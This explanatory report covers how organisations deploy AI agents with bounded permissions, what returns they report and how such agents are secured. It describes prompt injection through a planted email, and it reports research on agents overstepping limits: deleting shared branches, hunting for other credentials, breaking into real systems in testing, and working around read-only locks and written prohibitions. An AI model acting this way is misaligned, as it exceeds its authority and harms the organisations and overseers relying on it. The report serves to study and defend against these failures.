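# AI agents with bounded permissions: how organisations deploy them, what they return and how secure they are

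## What is an AI agent, and what does bounding its permissions mean?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Organisations connect agents to email accounts, code repositories, customer databases and payment systems so that the agents can finish work that a chatbot could only advise on. Each connection also increases the harm that an attack or error can do. Bounding an agent's permissions means limiting what it can read, change or send, and having something other than the AI model enforce the limit, such as the operating system, the database or a checkpoint that every request must pass.

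### The parts of an agent

People in the field used the word "agent" in conflicting senses for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the loop in more detail. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. For example, an employee might ask an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and files the claim in the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may take an unscripted step and ask whether it should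 fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

A tool call is a request by the agent to use a tool, for example to file the hotel charge. The model only writes the request, and other software, called the harness, carries it out. The harness connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its code runs. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model produces effects outside itself. In the expense case, the harness might hold every claim until the employee confirms it.

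Such choices change an agent's behaviour substantially. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless tasks to four coding products and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the task. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The product designed to ask before continuing had the lowest rates. However, a harness does not isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

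Harnesses need a way to connect to many different tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for this. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for separate, hand-built integrations, and the company has since given it to the Linux Foundation. A firm that puts an MCP server in front of its expense system can connect any agent that supports the protocol. The fifth version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026. By then, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 servers. A sample tool call in the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the name of a tool, "search", and one argument, the word "otters". This version repeats the tool's name in the header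 of each request, so a gateway between agent and server can allow or refuse the call without parsing the rest.

Most tools require proof that the caller has a right to use them. This proof is called a credential. A token is a digital credential that shows what its holder may do, such as file expense claims for one employee until six o'clock. A system can exchange a broad token for a narrower one before the agent uses any tools.

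The rule for how much a token should permit is least privilege, which means that an actor gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The expense agent, for example, may file claims but not approve them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and explains why companies fell short of it. Nobody could reissue an employee's access rights for every piece of work, so firms assigned them by job role instead. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that an agent's scope should follow the current task and that wider access should need explicit authorisation.

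Much of the worry about AI agents comes from prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where one email contains an instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. The user's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and a vulnerable model may act on either.

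### Reaching a system and having authority over it

OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would process a company's invoices. The employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, then decides whether to pay it or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

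Suppose a document-signing subscription that the invoice work depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The software stops because it has no rule for the situation. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task, since invoices cannot be processed without the subscription, and try to pay. The payment may well pass every technical check, because the vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit. But renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

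The agent had access to the payment system, but that didn't establish whether this payment was part of its job. In OpenAI's words, "A runtime credential is not task authority". A valid login lets the caller in, but the authority to do a particular thing has to come from the task. Engineers built ordinary access controls around people and fixed programs, and these controls rarely record what the task was. This gap seldom mattered much with employees, because most of them would have stopped to ask.

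Permissions should therefore specify the effects an agent may have. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends grants that are "task-shaped, not tool-shaped". Permission to use the payment system covers a tool, whereas permission to pay invoices that match an existing purchase order limits the effect and would not cover the renewal. OpenAI's own remedy ties authority to the task and adds an independent approval step, so the agent can pay routine invoices but a person must approve a new commitment.

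### How much harm is within reach

Comparing deployments requires some measure of what each agent could do, and OpenAI proposes three. The reachable surface is everything within the agent's reach, which includes the records and software it can open, the operations it can perform and the places where it could send information. The effective blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before another independent decision is required. None of the three has a unit, and reviewers could disagree about which of two effects is worse, but the measures draw attention to different faults.

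The guide applies them to an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve every outgoing message doesn't limit what the agent reads. By the time anyone looks at the draft, the agent has already opened the sensitive records, and if it has another permitted way to send data out, it can do so without approval. The table shows the same agent under increasingly tight controls.

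| | No controls | A person approves each email | Also one case at a time, and no other route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every case record, any outside address | Unchanged | One case record, one draft |
| Maximum completed effect | Sending sensitive records to an outsider | Reading any record, and disclosing it if another route exists | Reading one record and writing a draft |
| Effective blast radius | Disclosure of any record the agent can open | The same, through the other route or a draft the reviewer misjudges | One customer's data, if the reviewer passes a bad draft |

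Most of the improvement comes in the last column. An approval step on one action looks like a strong control when that action is considered alone, but the effective blast radius also includes what the agent can do through its other actions. Disclosure deserves more weight than its technical simplicity suggests, because reading a record changes nothing in the system, but the company can't recall the contents once they have left.

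### Why an agent takes a dangerous step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, lists four causes of a dangerous action.

The first item on the list is overeager behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's intended goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. When one user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the shared server. Another agent met a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Qu and colleagues define an action as overeager if the prompt authorises it neither explicitly nor implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something from a list of sensitive places. Under this definition, an agent can be overeager even if it completes its task perfectly.

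An honest mistake is a factual error, such as when the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. Prompt injection replaces the user's aim with an attacker's. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic did not see this in practice at the time of the post.

Anthropic has since become somewhat more critical of its models. In September 2026, after four incidents in which models under security testing broke into real systems, it reported biased reasoning and recklessness, which it classes as misalignment, but found no goals beyond the assigned task. One model had assumed that a real company was a fair target partly because its systems were reachable. This conduct is hard to classify as either overeagerness or misalignment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes the two by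 whose goal the model serves, and by that test the incidents were severe cases of overeagerness. The distinction matters a great deal to someone training a model but less to someone setting permissions, because a deleted database is lost whatever the cause.

### Limits and instructions

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to write the restriction into its prompt. An instruction works only by influencing what the model produces, and that influence can fail in several ways. Injected text can give the model competing instructions. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy can break a rule against touching live data while reasoning that it is complying. An overeager agent may treat the rule as an obstacle to get around, and a model with another goal may disregard it.

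A database that rejects delete commands from the agent's account rejects them in all these situations, because the outcome depends on the account and the command, not on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues similarly that a credential cannot leak from the agent's execution environment if it never enters it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround or an attacker.

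Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions with another model playing the user and simulating the computer's responses. The task required a change to a file marked read-only. Three recent models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs each. With a written prohibition in the project instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs. In one of them, it called the rule a hard constraint and then reasoned that it had to work around it. The lock was outside the model, but the agent often had the power to remove it, so it did not reliably limit the agent. An enforced limit must be one that the agent's own permissions do not allow it to remove.

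Other tests show the same pattern. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the threatening scenarios when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it had. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested several models on requests to unlock something. With the full policy in the prompt, the models still failed in 25% of cases on average, and the worst model failed in 88%. Giving the decision to a separate model reduced the average only to 18%, so using another model as the checker is not enough. A fixed check in ordinary code blocked all 5,550 unauthorised requests and allowed all 3,960 authorised ones.

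That perfect score depended on someone having already reduced the policy to exact conditions that code could test. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such gates help only where the state of the system determines whether an action is allowed. A gate can check whether a purchase order exists, for example, but not whether the finance director would want the purchase. Enforced limits also don't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as a wrong payment against a valid purchase order. For those cases, organisations rely on the model's own judgement or on approval by people, who tend to stop reading the requests when there are many.

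So instructions still have a role. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests, suitable for guidance but not where a fixed rule could do the job. But when Qu and colleagues removed the statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state the permitted scope in every prompt, alongside isolation and live monitoring.

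### Why organisations grant the access anyway

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, so not everyone sets them as tightly as possible. A year before writing its account of containment, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with each new capability or grant of access.

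*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the access the agent receives, because broad access helps it finish its task but also leaves it with permissions the task does not need. The agent can use those permissions if it follows an injected instruction, takes an overeager step or makes a mistake. For example, an expense agent needs access to the shared drive to look up the hotel cap, but that access also lets it read whatever else the company keeps there.

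## What return do organisations get from agents?

Organisations give agents access because they expect the work to be worth more than it costs. Return on investment measures this as the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. If an agent costs $100 to run and brings in $150, the return is 50%.

The gain from an agent is the labour it saves plus any extra output. The costs include model usage, integration with the company's systems, the time people spend reviewing the agent's work, and losses from its errors and from attacks. Surveys of returns rarely include an estimate of losses from attacks.

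Suppose an agent takes over invoice matching and saves the accounts team 100 hours a month at $40 an hour, worth $4,000. Each month, model usage costs $600, integration averages $500, reviewing the agent's work takes 25 hours ($1,000), and wrong payments cost $400. The company spends $2,500 and nets $1,500, a return of 60%. But it only realises the $4,000 if it uses the 100 hours to produce more or to run a smaller team. Otherwise, it has spent $2,500 for no gain.

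The size of a reported gain depends on whether it is measured per task, per business function or per firm. For invoice processing, these gains are the time saved on one invoice, the reduction in the accounts department's running costs and the increase in the firm's profit. Most of the impressive figures for AI are gains per task.

### What companies report

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Yet only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. That question covered every kind of AI, so the answers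 don't show how much agents alone contributed.

McKinsey classed about 6% of respondents (92 people) as high performers, meaning that they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. One in five respondents said that operating costs, including model usage costs, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. High performers were about three times as likely as the others to report that costs had constrained their use of coding agents, so such constraints don't necessarily mean that the agents are failing. All of these figures are respondents' own estimates. McKinsey advises companies on AI and has little reason to understate the benefits, which makes the flat profit figure more believable.

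Three working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, also rely on what companies report. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed finance executives in the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau.

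| Study | Who answered, and when | What they reported on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, May to June 2026 | Whether AI added to operating profit | 37% said it did |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI's effect on sales per employee over three years | 0.29% on average; 89% saw no effect |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 finance executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI's effect on revenue and employment in 2025 | A gain of 0.6% in revenue per worker |
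| Bonney and colleagues | A representative sample of US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | Where firms used AI, and whether they cut jobs | 18% used it in a business function; 2% cut jobs because of it |

Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. They also estimated AI's effects on revenue and employment, and subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gave a gain of only 0.6%. The economists think the difference probably reflects revenue that had yet to arrive and quality improvements that sales figures didn't yet capture. They note that the revenue and employment forecasts for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8%, which is consistent with the 2025 improvement taking a year to appear in the accounts. But those forecasts come from the same executives, who may have overestimated how much AI was helping.

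The executives in the four-country survey were also optimistic, expecting AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen in the previous three. Yotzov and colleagues show that their panels have forecast sales and employment well, but forecasts about AI have a worse record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

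The surveys also differ on how many firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues put the figure at 78% for the United States, while the Census survey found 18% in the same months. Yotzov and colleagues counted firms using any technology on a list that runs from text generation to robotics, whereas the Census counted firms using AI in a business function. The Census figure is also lower because many American firms are very small, and weighting it by employment raises it to 32%. These choices affect estimates of AI's average effect, because a firm that barely uses AI will report that it has had no effect.

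None of the four studies calculated a return on investment. Revenue per worker leaves out what the AI cost. Operating profit accounts for costs, but McKinsey mostly asked whether AI had affected it, not how the effect compared with the spending. A small effect on the whole firm can still be a high return, because most firms spend very little on AI. The median firm in the finance executives' survey had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. Extra profit of 0.1% of revenue, or $46,000, would more than cover that spending.

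### Surveys from companies that sell agents

Vendors' surveys report much better results. SoundHound, which sells conversational AI, has promoted a 96% success figure, based on whether agents met expectations. This figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 37% in McKinsey's survey, though the two are hard to reconcile.

Reported returns depend heavily on who was surveyed. A survey of only companies with agents in operation leaves out those that tried an agent and gave up, and those that decided against buying one. Many firms fall into these groups. More than 40% of the firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues had not invested in AI in 2025, and 42% of those non-investors considered the technology too immature. People who chose a product may also be reluctant to call it a disappointment.

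Whether an agent "met expectations" does not measure its return, even if the sample is representative and the answers are honest, because the question leaves out cost and has no fixed standard. A company that expected its agent to handle one call in ten can be satisfied when it does, even if those calls cost more than before. McKinsey's survey shows how much results depend on the question asked. Of the respondents who used AI in their work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share that saw any effect on their organisation's profit.

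### Two studies of programmers

Software development provides better evidence because its tools record each step. A developer saves changes to the code as a commit, then proposes adding them to the shared code in a pull request, which colleagues usually review. A release packages the finished software for users.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

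AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months to account for other influences. By this estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it came from AI. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limits on tool spending and many new codebases. In code dating from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44% in newer code.

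The study makes it possible to estimate part of the cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. If AI caused the whole doubling of output, $856 bought about 23 extra pull requests in April 2026, or about $37 each. If AI multiplied output by only 1.5, it bought about 15, at a little under $60 each. Either price looks low next to a developer's salary, but it excludes the time people spent writing instructions and reviewing results. Nobody measured what an extra pull request was worth to the company, so the return cannot be calculated from this study.

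Reviewers became scarce relative to the work. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect code that works today and later becomes expensive to maintain.

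In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether the extra code became finished software. They combined records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers with the developers' public activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

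Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The economists also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

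Developers chose when to start using AI, and may have started just as they were about to become busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two coding products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was associated with a 23% increase, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside developers. The large effect on coding activity is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. An older experiment also found an increase. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) gave autocomplete to randomly chosen developers at three companies and found that they completed 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error.

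### Where the gain is lost

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a weak-link model. In their model, each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as reviewing or testing. If people can't do more of that work, extra output from the previous stage is of limited use.

How limited depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above one, they replace each other fairly easily. The economists' estimate is 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and 0.25 on human effort. In the standard formula for this kind of production, if the previous stage's output grows to m times its old level and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows to

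(0.75 × m⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. The table applies the formula stage by stage, starting from the measured effect of autocomplete on lines of code. All values are multiples of the level before adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, calculated | Autocomplete and agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
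| Lines of code | 3.28 | (starting value) | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

The formula fits autocomplete well. As m grows without limit, the first term disappears and the result approaches 1.59, so even an infinite supply of code could raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%. After five stages, it would raise releases by about 9%. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and it is fitted to only a handful of data points, so these limits are illustrations, not forecasts.

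Agents exceeded the limit for autocomplete because they also do some of the later work. Agents that work alone can open pull requests themselves, and they raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. As agents take over more stages, more of the gain should reach releases.

More of the benefit can be lost between the finished work and the firm's profit. Saved hours lower costs only if the company reduces its staff or gives people other valuable work, and two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents reported little or no change in total employment because of AI. Some of the benefit may also go to customers. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that American industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. A company that passes on its savings to match its competitors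 becomes more productive without becoming more profitable.

### Customer service, finance and operations

The evidence for agents is thinner outside programming. As Baslandze and colleagues recount, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the best-known study of customer service, found that AI assistance made support staff significantly more productive, with the gains concentrated among less experienced workers. But those staff were still answering the customers themselves. An agent that issues refunds by itself could save more labour, but could also make mistakes that a support worker would have caught.

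McKinsey asked respondents whether AI had reduced costs in each function where their organisation used it. About 41% reported savings in supply chain management, 38% in service operations and 37% in manufacturing. Most of these savings were 10% or less. In software engineering, where coding agents are common, 33% reported savings. These shares are similar to the 37% who saw an effect on profit, but savings in one department can easily be too small to notice in the whole company's accounts.

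In finance, the executives' estimates of revenue and employment imply a productivity gain of about 0.8% in 2025, among the largest of any sector, and the executives expected more than 2% in 2026. These estimates and McKinsey's are reasonable evidence that many companies see some benefit, but only weakly indicate its size, because they don't come from audited accounts or from comparisons with similar departments that didn't use AI.

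### Old surveys or slow organisations?

One explanation for the modest returns is that the surveys are out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The three NBER surveys were complete by January 2026, so most of the experience they cover comes from a time when agents failed at nearly all such work.

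Improvements like this can suddenly turn a loss into a profit. For example, a project might be worth $500 and cost $20 for an agent to attempt and $50 for a person to check. With a success rate of 2.5%, the company spends $70 per attempt to get work worth $12.50 on average, a return of −82%. At 41.3%, the average value is $206.50 and the return is 195%. A company that surveyed its managers just before the change would have learned very little about returns after it.

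The second figure depends on the checker catching every failure. If it misses one failed project in ten and each missed failure costs $2,000 to fix, the return drops from 195% to about 10%. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds still needs careful review, and the software company ran short of review capacity.

A freelance project is also unusually easy to hand over, because someone has already separated it from the rest of the business, described what they want and supplied the necessary files. Work inside a company seldom arrives in that form, so some people think the bottleneck is reorganising the work. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This does not prove that redesign causes high returns, because companies that see early profits have more reason to continue redesigning.

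Evidence from an earlier generation of industrial AI gives the argument some support. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* used Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that AI lowered productivity and profitability at first, before longer-term gains. The firms had to adjust their core production processes, and their stocks of unfinished goods grew while they did so. Agents are a newer technology, so the delay may not be the same length. But a company still paying for the adjustment would report poor returns in a survey however capable its agents were.

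The two studies of programmers point to different answers on whether better models or practice matters more. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. The tool's effect on their commits rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice. At the software company, He and colleagues found that output grew with each developer's accumulated use of AI, and that AI users did not pull ahead of non-users after any new model. Their comparison with non-users was weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by early 2026, and the method cannot detect a benefit that reached everyone at the same time.

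Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the process. Better models account for much of the growth in what agents can produce, and if the weakness of earlier models was the main obstacle, the next rounds of the surveys should show larger effects. But the weak-link results suggest that profit will keep growing more slowly than output wherever people still have to review, approve and release the work. Companies can relieve that bottleneck by letting agents do more of the later steps, such as merging code or paying invoices. Those steps require permission to change something that matters, so the pursuit of higher returns pushes companies to give agents wider access.

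## How are agents in production built?

Giving an agent wider access is riskier in some designs than in others. The designs differ in who or what chooses the agent's next step and in where a person or a rule can stop it. Four designs are common, and many systems combine them.

### Four designs

In a fixed workflow, developers write the sequence of steps in advance and call a model at set points. For example, a model might extract the vendor and amount from an invoice, ordinary code might look up the purchase order, and a model might then explain any mismatch before a clerk decides. The model influences what happens within a step but can't add or skip one. Because the sequence is fixed, developers can put a check or an approval between any two steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It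 always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it chooses only how to complete each subtask.

Some researchers would not call every such system an agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the word only for systems in which a model works in a loop. The insurance system probably qualifies because the model has freedom within its subtasks, but a workflow that only calls a model to fill in a form would not. Statistics about "agents" therefore depend on which definition the researchers used.

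A single agent in a loop receives a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Given the same invoice, it may search the inbox for a corrected version, check the vendor record or write to the supplier, in any order. Nobody knows the sequence in advance, so the controls have to apply to each tool call. The harness can refuse a call, hold it for approval or end the run after a set number of steps, and the user can interrupt.

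Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and Claude Code divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions. In a model's analysis of the transcripts, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users who set the goal therefore usually left the agent to make most of the choices that permissions govern.

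A lead agent decides how to divide a job among subagents, and each subagent chooses its own steps. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) explains that each subagent in Claude Code has its own instructions, tools and context window (the text its model can take into account), and returns its result to the agent that started it. A person who follows only the lead's conversation sees the assignments and results but may miss the subagents' tool calls, so rules on tool calls have to cover the subagents too.

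Products differ in whether and how they let agents start other agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding systems, found that Aider is limited to one agent by design, whereas Claude Code's agents can start subagents that start their own. OpenAI's Codex forbids subagents unless the user permits them, according to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026). In that paper's experiments, the subagents ran in the same container as the lead agent and worked on the same files, so splitting the work did not narrow any agent's access. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) describes a product in which each subagent has its own tools, which makes narrower permissions possible, but the subagents share a filesystem. Reid and colleagues recommend that a new agent generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions.

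The fourth design is a coding agent whose final output is a proposed change. The agent edits a copy of the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, choosing its own steps throughout. It then opens a pull request, which automated checks or a reviewer can reject. If the agent can't merge its own work and has no other way to affect systems outside its copy, the worst it can do alone is propose a bad change. An agent that holds credentials for a live database can do damage before anyone reviews its code. The safeguard also depends on the review taking place, and at the software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes.

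### What teams reported in 2025

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They based their main survey results on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 80% were meant to increase productivity and 93% served people, not other software. About half served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they deployed internally first because mistakes there did less harm and experts were on hand to catch them.

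Most teams tightly controlled their agents. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agents followed structured workflows. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with automated tests on the results. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

The main reason was reliability, which also explains why the number of steps matters. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs an error completes five steps correctly 77% of the time, ten steps 60% and fifty steps only 8%. With 99% reliability per step, it completes fifty steps correctly 61% of the time. Real agents do repair some of their errors, especially in code, where a failed test reveals the problem quickly. But the calculation shows why teams added early checkpoints, and why a modest improvement in a model can make much longer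 runs practical.

Outside programming, errors can take much longer to appear. The team behind the insurance agent might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. For this reason, 74% of surveyed systems relied on human evaluation. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which left time for a person to check their work.

Some teams kept old models running because an upgrade could break a workflow built around the previous model's behaviour, and this problem persists. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of additional engineering. Restrictions written into a prompt need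 testing again after such a swap, while limits that the database enforces should still work.

### How those teams handled security

The interviewed teams prioritised output quality over security and mostly treated security as a by-product of restricting the agent. Six teams made their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates faults in live services, writes bug reports and proposes a plan that engineers then carry out. Three teams ran agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. One of these agents rewrites code in a mirrored copy of the codebase, and its changes reach the real codebase only after software has verified them.

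Another team built its own layer of functions around its production tools and let the agent call only those functions. One team gave the agent the same role-based permissions as its user, but reported that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. At most 11 of the 20 teams described at least one of these four practices.

An agent with read-only access can still disclose data, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The interviews contain little evidence that teams had checked whether their read-only agents could send data out.

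The study's sample limits how far its percentages apply. The researchers started with teams in their professional network and circulated the survey through events at Berkeley, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies that had abandoned their agents were largely absent. Respondents could skip questions, so the figure for steps is based on 60 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well behind the best. Pan and colleagues present their findings as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

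### Evidence from a million tool calls

Usage records don't rely on developers' own descriptions of their agents. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and had Claude classify each one from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

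These reassuring figures are estimates made by Claude. When staff checked its work, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. The company also couldn't see its customers' wider systems, so it may have missed safeguards there, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests.

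The share of irreversible actions is also low partly because it is measured per call rather than per task. If an agent edits 99 files and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the task still ends with an action that nobody can undo. In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

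The same study used Claude Code sessions to examine how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping.)

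Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, interrupting an agent protects against different errors than approving each action does. Users can redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but they can't step in fast enough to prevent a deletion that takes less than a second.

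### What developers disclose about their products

Many organisations buy an agent instead of building one, and have to rely on the developer's documentation to learn at what points they can stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

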